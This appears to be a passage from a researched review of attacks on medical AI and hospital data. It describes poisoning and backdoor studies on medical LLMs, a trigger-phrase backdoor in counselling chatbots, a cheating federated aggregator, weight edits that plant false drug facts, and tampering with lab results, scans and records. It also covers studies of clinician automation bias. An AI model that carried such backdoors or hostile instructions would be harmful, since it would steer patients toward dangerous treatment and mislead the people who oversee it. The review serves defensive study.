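GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 70B changed in much the same way. Llama recommended the dangerous pair to 94.5% of patients after fine-tuning on harmful answers, compared with 5.5% after fine-tuning on normal ones. The models also gave plausible reasons for their advice. The altered answers included ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

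Accuracy tests did little to reveal the attacks. The version of GPT-4o that ordered unnecessary scans scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three medical benchmarks. Of the other two poisoned versions, the vaccine version lost 3.7 points on one benchmark and the drug version lost 6.5 on another, both larger drops than chance would easily explain. But the researchers could see these drops only by comparing the scores with those of a clean version. A hospital that buys one finished model has no clean version, and the scores look ordinary on their own.

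Even the recommendations would be hard to judge without a comparison, because unaltered models recommended the vaccine to anywhere from 8% of patients (Llama-2 70B) to 100% (GPT-4). A low rate therefore does not prove that anyone has tampered with the model.

Yang and colleagues did find two possible signs of tampering. The poisoned versions of Llama-3.3 tended to have larger values in the weights that fine-tuning added, although an inspector would need a clean version for comparison here too. Rewording the questions also cut the average success rate of the fine-tuning attack on GPT-4o by about 43%, but only by about 10% when the attackers had included reworded questions in their training data.

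### A few hundred examples, or most of the data?

Yang and colleagues report that their fine-tuning attack needed a large share of poisoned examples. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect kept growing until about 75% of the examples were poisoned. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. From a review of 41 security studies, they concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are typically enough for an attack to succeed at least 60% of the time, however large the dataset.

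The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Abtahi and colleagues measure success as the share of trigger-containing inputs that produce the attacker's output. Yang and colleagues used no trigger, so in a mixed dataset the normal and harmful examples gave opposite answers to the same question, and the model learned from both. An attacker who wants to change the advice for all patients therefore has to outweigh the normal examples, while a few hundred harmful examples may be enough to change it only for patients whose notes contain a certain phrase. The absolute numbers are also not far apart, since half of a 1,000-example dataset is 500 examples.

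The figure of 100 to 500 comes mostly from outside medicine. Abtahi and colleagues list clinical documentation as the application for one set of results, but describe the underlying experiments as tests on standard language datasets. The language models in those studies had at most 13 billion parameters, but Abtahi and colleagues note that health care increasingly uses models with more than 100 billion. They did not attack any clinical system themselves.

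A more recent experiment is closer to a clinical case. Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026), in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, poisoned the training data of Chinese-language counselling chatbots. In their scenario, two people sign up to contribute practice conversations, one as the client and the other as the counsellor, and agree in advance what to write. They aim to make the chatbot recommend a particular antidepressant when a user writes a trigger phrase. A distressed person might naturally use this phrase, so the attackers don't have to do anything after the chatbot's release.

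With 500 poisoned conversations in the training data, the chatbots named an antidepressant in their next reply in 82% to 92% of test conversations that contained the phrase. The unpoisoned chatbots never did. With 100, the rate was 8% to 19%. In conversations without the phrase, the poisoned chatbots almost never named a drug, and their scores for counselling quality hardly changed. In a slower version of the attack, the chatbot comforted the client, then raised the idea of medication, and named a drug in its third reply. It completed this sequence 57% to 66% of the time. The filters the researchers tried on the training data missed nearly all the poisoned conversations.

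The attackers supplied about 10% of the conversations in one training set and 17% in the other. Xia and colleagues report a poisoned share of less than 0.6% because they count individual replies instead of whole conversations. Two contributors would have to write a great deal to supply that many conversations, and a developer might well notice how much of the data came from them.

The study dates from November 2026, but it used two small models from 2024, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B. These limits matter less for hospitals that build their own tools, because *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes fine-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters as the usual choice for specialist uses. The study is weaker evidence about services that run on the largest commercial models.

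### Models that hospitals train together

Hospitals that can't share patient records sometimes use federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which averages them into one shared model. Every participating hospital then uses that model, so one attack can affect patients at all of them.

Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which one dishonest or hacked hospital, among 20 to 50 participants, exploits this. If 50 hospitals each contribute 20,000 samples, 250 poisoned ones make up only 0.025% of the total. The privacy rules that keep records inside each hospital also prevent the others from checking them.

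The organisation that runs the server is in an even better position to attack the model. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, tested a server whose operator secretly works for an advertiser. The shared model answers medical questions normally, but when a user asks it to suggest a clinic, it adds a recommendation for the advertiser's clinic to its answer.

The server never receives any patient records, but the researchers showed that it can reconstruct approximations of the training text from the weight changes that hospitals send it. When they poisoned a model with reconstructions of 5% to 20% of the text, the backdoor worked nearly 100% of the time, with little loss of quality on ordinary questions. When they used invented medical questions instead, the backdoor worked 93% of the time, but the quality of ordinary answers fell from 7.7 to 4.7 out of 10, which users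 would probably notice. With the hospitals' real data, quality stayed at 7.5. The main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B, another small model from 2024.

An accuracy test is unlikely to reveal this backdoor unless it includes requests for a clinic. Even then, a tester might see nothing wrong with a helpful answer that ends with a local clinic.

### Editing a fact in the weights

Someone with access to a model's weights can change them without any training data. For a commercial model such as GPT-4o, that means the company's staff or someone who has broken into its systems. Hospitals like open models because they can run these models on their own computers and keep patient data in the building. But open models are more exposed, because the weights often come from a public repository where other groups upload modified versions. An edit by a hospital's technician would affect only that hospital,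 while an edit in a popular public version could reach every hospital that downloads it.

*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) showed how precise such an edit can be. Some layers of a language model work roughly like a lookup table. They take in numbers that represent a subject, such as insulin, and output numbers that represent what the model associates with it. The researchers calculated a change to one of these layers that gave a chosen subject a false association and left other subjects almost unaffected. The edit changed about 1.1% of the model's weights.

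The researchers tried this with 1,025 false biomedical statements. The edits made the model much more likely to complete a sentence with the false claim and less likely to complete it with the true one, even when the sentence was reworded. The errors also spread to related questions. In one case, an edited model's answers repeatedly described nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar.

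To test whether the edits could be detected, Han and colleagues measured how well the edited models predicted ordinary text, and found no change. This is a weak test, since one false fact about one drug would hardly affect the result. In a second experiment, they edited Llama-3 8B with 1,048 false statements, each linked to a question from the American medical licensing exam. The edited model gave a different answer from the original, though not necessarily a wrong one, on 36.0% of the questions. An exam might well detect that many edits, but an attacker who wants to promote one drug needs only a few.

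The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested, GPT-J (from 2021), Llama-2, Llama-3 and the medical model Meditron, are much smaller than those of 2026. It shows that such edits are possible, but not how well they would work on the larger models.

### Updates and standing instructions

A supplier already controls the product, so it doesn't need any of these techniques. It can replace the model in a routine update or rewrite the standing instructions. A dishonest employee or an intruder with the right account can do the same. Practice Fusion's paid opioid alerts came from the supplier itself.

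Standing instructions are the easiest part to change because they are ordinary text. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, hostile instructions, hidden from the person asking the question, changed GPT-4o's recommendations about as much as fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful answers did. Such a change takes effect with the next question for every clinician whose software uses those instructions.

The attack depends on the model's ability to follow instructions. When attacked, PMC-Llama 13B, an older medical model that follows instructions poorly, recommended the dangerous drug pair for 11.4% of patients, while the much more capable Llama-3.3 70B recommended it for 86.0%. Yang and colleagues found no sign that newer models were more resistant, although the newest models they tested were from 2024.

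Published benchmark scores don't help here, because developers usually test a model without the instructions that a particular product adds. A hospital can test the complete product before buying it, but the results apply only to that version. If the supplier later changes the model or the instructions, the hospital has to repeat its tests, but it may not know that anything has changed.

Abtahi and colleagues consider an attack on a company that sells a medical model to many hospitals. In their scenario, an intruder or employee adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples during pretraining, and the backdoor survives when each hospital fine-tunes its own copy. They estimate that the attack would affect 50 to 200 institutions. The number could be much higher for a supplier as large as Epic. Each hospital would see only a few odd recommendations for its own patients and might attribute them to a local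 problem.

Abtahi and colleagues compare this with the attack on SolarWinds, a software company whose compromised updates went out to thousands of organisations. That attack supports the idea that one supplier can spread an attack widely, but it involved altered software rather than an altered medical model. They describe all their scenarios as projections rather than documented incidents, and their estimate that detection would take more than a year in the supplier case is expert judgement.

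According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, injected text is often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. That seems right for attacks by outsiders. Someone who plants false articles on the web may wait months for the next model and cannot know whether its developer used them. The comparison is less reassuring about suppliers and their staff, because an employee who edits the standing instructions can see the effect the same day. Unless the supplier keeps a secure record of every version, the employee can also hide the edit by reversing it before anyone investigates.

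## Attacks on patient data and on the software around the model

An attacker can also falsify the facts about the patient without changing the model or its instructions. If the record gives the wrong weight, omits an allergy or holds an altered scan, even a model that makes no mistakes will give bad advice. Unlike the planted notes described earlier, a false number contains no instruction or argument, so a program that screens text for hostile wording won't detect it.

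The model can't tell whether a laboratory measured a potassium level or an intruder typed it, because it receives the same tokens either way. It might notice a value that doesn't fit the rest of the record, but an attacker can avoid this by choosing one that fits. The doctor usually reads the same value from the same database, so if the model's advice agrees with the record, that shows only that the model read the number correctly.

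### A correct rule and a false kidney result

Suppose the model suggests levofloxacin because the woman with pneumonia can't take penicillin. The kidneys remove this antibiotic from the body, so it builds up if they work poorly, and the dosing on its American label depends on kidney function. The dose is 750 mg every 24 hours for patients whose creatinine clearance is at least 50 millilitres a minute, and 750 mg every 48 hours for those between 20 and 49.

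Creatinine is a waste product, and its clearance measures how fast the kidneys remove it. Doctors often estimate clearance with the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which uses age in years, weight in kilograms and the creatinine level in the blood in milligrams per decilitre:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women

Say the woman is 80 and weighs 60 kg. Her true creatinine is 1.8, but someone changes it to 0.8 before it reaches the record.

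| | True result | Falsified result |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1.8 mg/dL | 0.8 mg/dL |
| Estimated clearance | 24 mL/min | 53 mL/min |
| Levofloxacin dose | 750 mg every 48 hours | 750 mg every 24 hours |

She now gets the drug twice as often as she should. If treatment continued long enough, the average level in her blood would be about twice what the rule is meant to produce. Too much levofloxacin can cause seizures and disturb the heart's rhythm. Yet the model has applied the rule correctly, and a pharmacist who repeats the calculation will also get 53. A creatinine of 0.8 is normal and 750 mg a day is a standard dose, so neither is likely to trigger an alert.

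To get the same wrong dose by falsifying her weight, the attacker would have to enter nearly 130 kg, and a nurse can see that she doesn't weigh that, but nobody can tell her creatinine level by looking at her. An earlier result of 1.8 might make a doctor wonder why her kidneys had suddenly recovered, but a patient new to the hospital may have no earlier result. A second blood test would help only if its result reached the doctor by a route the attacker didn't control, which is why some safeguards need an independent source of data.

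### Results on their way to the record

Laboratory machines send results to the patient's record in messages that follow HL7, a set of standards for exchanging data between hospital systems. UC San Diego's *How unsecured, obsolete medical record systems and medical devices put patient lives* (2018) describes these messages as unencrypted text on networks that require no password. The messages can also carry other facts that affect treatment. WithSecure's *HL7Magic*, which presents a tool for testing medical devices, lists parts of a message that hold the patient's identity and allergies.

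A team from UC San Diego and UC Davis demonstrated an attack on these messages at a security conference in August 2018, in a talk called *Pestilential Protocol*. The team built a test network of laboratory devices, computers and servers, and placed a computer between the laboratory equipment and the record system. That computer intercepted results, changed them and sent them on. An attacker would need a similar position inside a hospital's network.

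In one test, the researchers altered normal blood results to look like diabetic ketoacidosis, a severe complication of diabetes. Doctors treat it with an insulin drip, which could put a healthy patient into a coma or kill them. In another, they made a normal potassium level look extremely low. Doctors usually treat that with a potassium drip, which would probably kill a healthy patient.

The demonstration showed that a computer in the right place could change the results. The physicians on the team predicted the treatments but did not test whether other doctors would act on the altered results. Many doctors would probably repeat a test that suggested a life-threatening illness in someone who looked well. The false creatinine result in the example above is less dramatic but might be more dangerous, because it gives nobody a reason to repeat the test.

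### Cancer added to scans and removed from them

A scanner sends its scans to an image archive, which stores them and sends them to radiologists. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, studied whether an attacker could gain access to scans along this route and whether altered scans would deceive the people and software that read them.

With a hospital's permission, researchers tested the security of its radiology department. They got in at night, when cleaners had opened the doors, and took 30 seconds to install a small hidden computer on the CT scanner's network connection. It intercepted an unencrypted scan of a medical dummy and, within ten minutes, had also collected the login details of more than 27 staff members. The supplier of the archive software, which had over 2,000 installations, told the researchers that hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common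 practice".

For the second part, the researchers trained two neural networks on lung scans from a public collection, one on large nodules (lumps that may be cancer) and the other on tiny harmless ones. Each network could redraw a small region of a scan to match the tissue around it, so the first could add cancers and the second could remove them. Training each network took 26 hours on a single graphics card.

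Three radiologists then read 80 complete scans without knowing that some had been altered. The researchers had added cancer to 30, removed it from 30 and left 20 unaltered. They also gave the same scans to detection software that had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer.

| Reader | Added cancers accepted as real | Removed cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years' experience | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
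| Radiologist, 5 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Radiologist, 7 years' experience | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Detection software | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

On the unaltered scans, the software made no errors and the radiologists made one in 60 readings, so the readers were not simply bad at the task. By these counts, the attack deceived the radiologists 99% of the time when it added cancer and 90% of the time when it removed it. (The paper's text gives 94% for removal in one place and 95.8% in another. It also says that the software failed on every altered scan, although its own counts show four exceptions.)

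After Mirsky and colleagues told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients whose scans had cancers added and 87% of those whose scans had cancers removed, according to the paper's introduction. The results section gives 70% and 90%. The radiologists also labelled some genuine scans as fake. One radiologist learned to recognise a pattern that revealed several of the added cancers.

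The radiologists judged that all of the added cancers needed follow-up and that about a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. A biopsy would find healthy tissue, so the hospital might discover that a cancer was false, but only after the patient had had an unnecessary procedure. A cancer erased from a scan is harder to discover because a clear scan often ends the investigation. There is then no order for anyone to check, as with the antibiotic that a doctor decides not to prescribe.

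Deception was probably somewhat easier in the experiment than it would be in practice, where radiologists can often compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones and can discuss an odd result with the doctor who requested it. The researchers also tested access and deception separately, and never showed an altered scan to the hospital's own doctors.

### What has changed since

Researchers have worked on software that detects altered scans. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021), for example, compares several methods. Mirsky and colleagues thought the best protection was for the scanner to add a digital signature, a code that no longer matches the image if anyone changes it. The standard file format for scans already allowed this in 2019, but Mirsky's team had never seen a hospital archive use it.

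Professional bodies now treat tampering as a problem for radiology departments. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports that the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) have issued joint cybersecurity guidelines, which four of the authors presented at SIIM's 2026 meeting. SIIM's *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* includes AI applications among the systems at risk and mentions threats to data integrity and patient safety.

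The team behind the laboratory demonstration wanted hospitals to move to FHIR, a newer standard that allows encrypted messages. They also wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, to consider cybersecurity before it approves a device. American law has required this for new connected devices since 2023, but the requirement does little for equipment hospitals already own. In 2018, UC San Diego noted that many devices still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer patched, and that some were too old to upgrade.

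### Accounts and connecting programs

An attacker logged in to a nurse's account can enter a false weight or delete an allergy, just as a nurse would when correcting the record, without having to intercept any data.

Software flaws can let an account do more than it is permitted to do. OpenEMR is a free record system used by an estimated 100,000 medical providers. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25744*, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, describes how a user with permission to write notes could overwrite the vital signs of any patient in the system. The software did not check whether the measurements belonged to the user's own patient, which makes this privilege escalation in the ordinary sense. It could also lead to clinical privilege escalation if a dosing tool then used the false measurements. The developers fixed the flaw in version 8.0.0.2.

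A program that links an AI model to the record also typically holds credentials for an interface through which it requests data. An attacker who controls that program can change a value after it leaves the record, so that the model receives a creatinine of 0.8 while the record still shows 1.8. An attacker who controls the server that runs the model can do the same, and could also rewrite the model's answer on its way back. These attacks are easier to catch than a falsified laboratory message, because a doctor who opens the record will find the true result. However, doctors may not check the record, because the tool is meant to save them that work.

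### Flaws found in 2026

Most of the known flaws were reported by researchers or manufacturers, with no public evidence that attackers had used them. Several would still have let an attacker change clinical data.

In November, Yesil Science's *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (2026) reported a class 2 recall, the middle of the FDA's three levels, for an image archive made by Intelerad Medical Systems. An attacker could take over an administrator's session, then change or delete stored studies and lock out legitimate users. Hospitals could keep using the software, but Intelerad told them to restrict access while it developed a fix.

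Ordinary bugs can do similar damage. Health Canada published a separate recall of IntelePACS for an error that could permanently erase clinical information when staff edited a study. A hospital that finds information missing may therefore have good reason to suspect a bug before an attack.

GE HealthCare recalled two imaging products over security flaws. The FDA warns in its notice that Centricity Universal Viewer, which displays mammograms and other images, could expose login details on a workstation and that someone might use them to manipulate data. The flaw affected versions 7.0 to 7.0 SP2.0.1 (Iversen, 2026, *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall*). The other recall covered only 24 CT systems in the United States (Iversen, 2026, *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability*). The weakness was in how a linked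 server checked users' identities.

OpenEMR had further flaws in the parts that handle images. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25927* describes one that let a logged-in user change the annotations on any stored scan. NVD's *CVE-2026-25928* describes another that could have let a user with permission to export images run programs on the server. Earlier in the year, SecurityWeek reported two critical flaws that would let anyone with a login compromise the whole database. The developers have fixed the annotation and export flaws, but each clinic still has to install the new version.

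AI models are now finding such flaws. At the start of October, Google said that its Gemini 4 Argon model had discovered a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the flaw exposed sensitive data. This makes it a threat to privacy, but the announcement does not show that an attacker could also have altered results. The public reports did not name the software's vendor, so a hospital could not tell from them whether it was affected. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first offered the model to selected security teams. This gives defenders some time to find flaws before attackers have the same help.

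That time may be short. In November, after a federal warning, American hospitals hurried to fix a flaw in Java, a widely used programming platform. They had to search their networks, medical devices and internet-facing programs for it. Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association knew of no disruption beyond the work of responding.

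### Flaws and credentials that attackers have used

When SecurityWeek described the OpenEMR database flaws, there appeared to be no public reports of anyone exploiting the software outside a test. That changed in November, when more than 100 OpenEMR flaws became public. Starks (2026) reports in *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR* that the security company VulnCheck saw the first attacks within 24 hours of disclosure.

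VulnCheck saw the attacks on decoy servers it runs to attract attackers. The intruders tried to steal database credentials and install programs that would let them return. VulnCheck attributed the attacks to a small number of groups with their own tools, possibly built with AI. None of the flaws was on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities by November 30, so a clinic that used the list to decide what to fix first would have had no warning.

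A decoy has no patients, so these attacks don't show that anyone has altered a real record. The attackers may only have wanted data to sell. But someone with the credentials for a clinic's database may be able to change a result as well as copy it, and a change made directly in the database could bypass the software that logs who edited what.

Attackers have also reached real patients' data through a connecting program. In September, the health-record company Veradigm disclosed that intruders had broken into one of its vendors and stolen credentials for an interface to Veradigm's systems. The intruders used those credentials to download personal data, including some Social Security numbers (Greig, 2026, *Electronic health record company says customer data stolen in breach*). Veradigm said that no clinical data was involved, and nothing suggests that the theft affected anyone's treatment.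 But an AI supplier whose tool files notes or drafts orders needs credentials that can write to the record. Someone who stole those could add or delete an allergy, and the change would be recorded as the tool's.

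## How often clinicians act on wrong advice

With most clinical AI tools, a clinician must sign off before the output can affect treatment. An attacker who has planted a sentence in a letter, altered a model or falsified a blood result therefore still has to get a clinician to act on the wrong advice. Two experiments show how often clinicians abandoned a correct first answer when the software disagreed. They did so in about a third of such cases in one experiment and about half in the other. They were much better at resisting advice that was plainly dangerous.

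*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In a commission error, the clinician adopts wrong advice, as when a tool recommends amoxicillin for the woman with pneumonia and her doctor prescribes it despite seeing her penicillin allergy in the record. In an omission error, the clinician misses a problem because the software didn't point it out. This would happen if the tool's summary left out the allergy and the doctor never looked for it. Most of the experiments below test commission errors.

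### Trials with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

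Physicians who received the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the altered ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones.

The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than this. The averages appear to include the three cases with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never looked at the advice.

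*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that cites its sources. Forty-six physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw the tool's answer and the passages it cited, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 decisions the physician was right at first and the tool was wrong, and in 17 of these (35%) the physician gave up the right answer.

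The citations seem to have mattered a great deal. Before making a final choice, the physicians rated whether each cited passage supported the tool's answer. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no passage supported the tool's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The samples are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more inclined to see support for the tool's.

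The model produced the errors in this study itself, so the passages it cited could only seem to support them. If an attacker plants a false guideline, the tool cites a passage that states the wrong answer, and a doctor who carefully reads the source will find that it matches the tool's answer.

### Two ways to count the same mistakes

Some studies report much lower rates. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI estimate. The researchers counted a harmful switch when a person's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold, but the AI's estimate and the person's second estimate were both on the wrong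 side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. Earlier medical studies had found 6% to 11%.

However, the 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right or the person was wrong from the start, and a harmful switch was impossible in either case.

In the Swedish study *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary care physicians and medical students, first without advice and then with invented AI advice. The participants had to tell acute infections, which doctors often treat with antibiotics, from other fluid behind the eardrum and from healthy ears. The advice was wrong for three photographs. With the advice, overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but accuracy on those three photographs fell from 41% to 25%.

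| Study | Harmful switches, as a share of all assessments | Harmful switches, as a share of cases where the clinician was right and the advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 38 of 560 (7%) | not reported |
| Chanda and colleagues | 17 of 736 (2%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| Hedman and colleagues | 174 of 5,439 (3%) | 174 of 322 (54%) |

A hospital can use the middle column to estimate how many new mistakes an ordinary, mostly accurate tool will cause. The right-hand column is closer to an attacker's chance of success, because the attacker makes sure the advice is wrong.

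Even the right-hand column slightly overstates the influence of the advice, since people also change their answers for no clear reason. When the invented AI agreed with a correct first answer, the Swedish participants still switched to a wrong one 9% of the time. The three photographs with wrong advice were also harder than the rest, so the participants may have been less sure of their first answers.

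### What raises the risk

Inexperience is the best-documented factor. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort mammograms into the standard categories that help doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
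|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but it had only five people. These figures also compare readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, not to unaided readings, so part of each gap comes from the help the right suggestions gave.

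Wrong advice also lowered accuracy in other studies. On the three Swedish photographs with wrong advice, medical students' accuracy fell from 35% to 17%, and that of physicians with at least 11 years' experience fell from 56% to 36%. Both groups lost about the same number of points, so the experienced physicians did better mainly because they knew more to begin with. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students.

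A record of good advice also makes people less careful. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the first ten suggestions in the mammography experiment were all correct, which served to establish the system's credibility. Trusting a tool with a good record is usually sensible. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who disagreed with an AI system accepted its diagnosis 79% of the time, and 96% of the diagnoses they accepted were right. Professors accepted it in 66% of disagreements, compared with 80% to 84% for trainees. But clinicians who have learned that accepting the system's advice is nearly always correct will probably keep doing so after someone tampers with it. An attacker who waits until users trust the tool, or who alters its advice on only one drug, benefits from the tool's correct answers.

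The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In the pathology experiment, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Harmful switches were equally common with and without it, at 19 of 280 each. In those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases this difference could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer that people generally moved closer to the AI's estimates under the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues note that research outside medicine has found both more and less reliance on automation under time pressure. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from the number of patients still waiting.

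The last factor is a default, a value the software has already filled in. When a health system lowered the number of opioid pills its software entered by default after minor surgery from 30 to 12, the median prescription fell from 30 pills to 20. Chiu and colleagues reported this in 2018 in *Association of Lowering Default Pill Counts in Electronic Medical Record Systems With Postoperative Opioid Prescribing After Ambulatory Surgery*. The software made no recommendation, and surgeons could type any number. The new default was meant to protect patients, but someone who can edit a default could use the same effect to raise a dose. A drafted order is a more complete default, because it fills in the drug, the dose and the duration.

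### Whether reasons help

Explaining a tool's advice may not help clinicians notice when it is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. It fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and by 9.1 points when the same advice came with an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The difference between the two drops was well within the range of chance.

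These explanations should have revealed the bias because, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But participants may not have known how to interpret a highlighted region, and explanations in words might work better.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, with or without advice from GPT-4. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

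Their figures on wrong diagnoses support this only weakly. When GPT-4 was wrong, the radiologists gave the same diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% without it, so the reasoning did not make them noticeably better at rejecting errors. Part of the benefit may have come from GPT-4's own accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. When the researchers looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

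Of the advice formats compared, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses seemed to do the most harm. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis too 63% to 80% of the time. The comparison uses only four to seven cases with wrong advice per format, and the formats did not all use the same cases, so some cases may have been harder regardless of format.

There is better evidence for direct warnings than for explanations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. This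 group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. Such ratings might expose a single altered model, but they probably wouldn't expose a falsified creatinine result, because all three models would be given the same false value.

### When clinicians refuse

Other findings seem to contradict this. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI and said whether they would stop the system from giving those doses automatically.

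Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting requests for a second opinion. When a nurse then argued for the AI's unsafe dose, only two physicians switched from stopping it to accepting it.

The conditions made the unsafe advice easier to refuse. The unsafe doses were extreme, such as a large increase in the blood-pressure drug for a patient whose pressure was already high. The physicians had no time limit, had already committed to a dose of their own, and knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively. They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, so some of their caution was general distrust.

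Eye-tracking data from half of the physicians show that they looked more at the AI's screen after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one, but that they did not look back more at the chart or the monitor. They seem to have noticed that the dose was strange without checking it against the patient's data. Physicians would catch a tenfold overdose this way, but probably not levofloxacin every 24 hours instead of every 48.

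Doctors also ignore most of the warnings their record systems already give them. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The trade magazine *Medical Economics* reports that people distrust algorithmic advice in about 75% of studies on the subject, and that highly trained experts distrust it most.

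The same doctor can dismiss alerts all day and still accept a bad draft, because both are the easy choice. An alert appears after the doctor has decided on an order, and following it means thinking again and writing another order, while ignoring it usually takes a click. Accepting a draft also takes only a click, and a doctor who rejects it has to do the work. Doctors also have more reason to trust a good language model, which is usually right, than alerts, many of which are irrelevant to the patient. Finally, an early suggestion can shape a doctor's decision, whereas an alert makes the doctor defend a decision already made.

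Plausibility matters as well, and a doctor doesn't have to accept advice completely for it to have an effect. Researchers measure partial influence with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) ÷ (advice − first choice)

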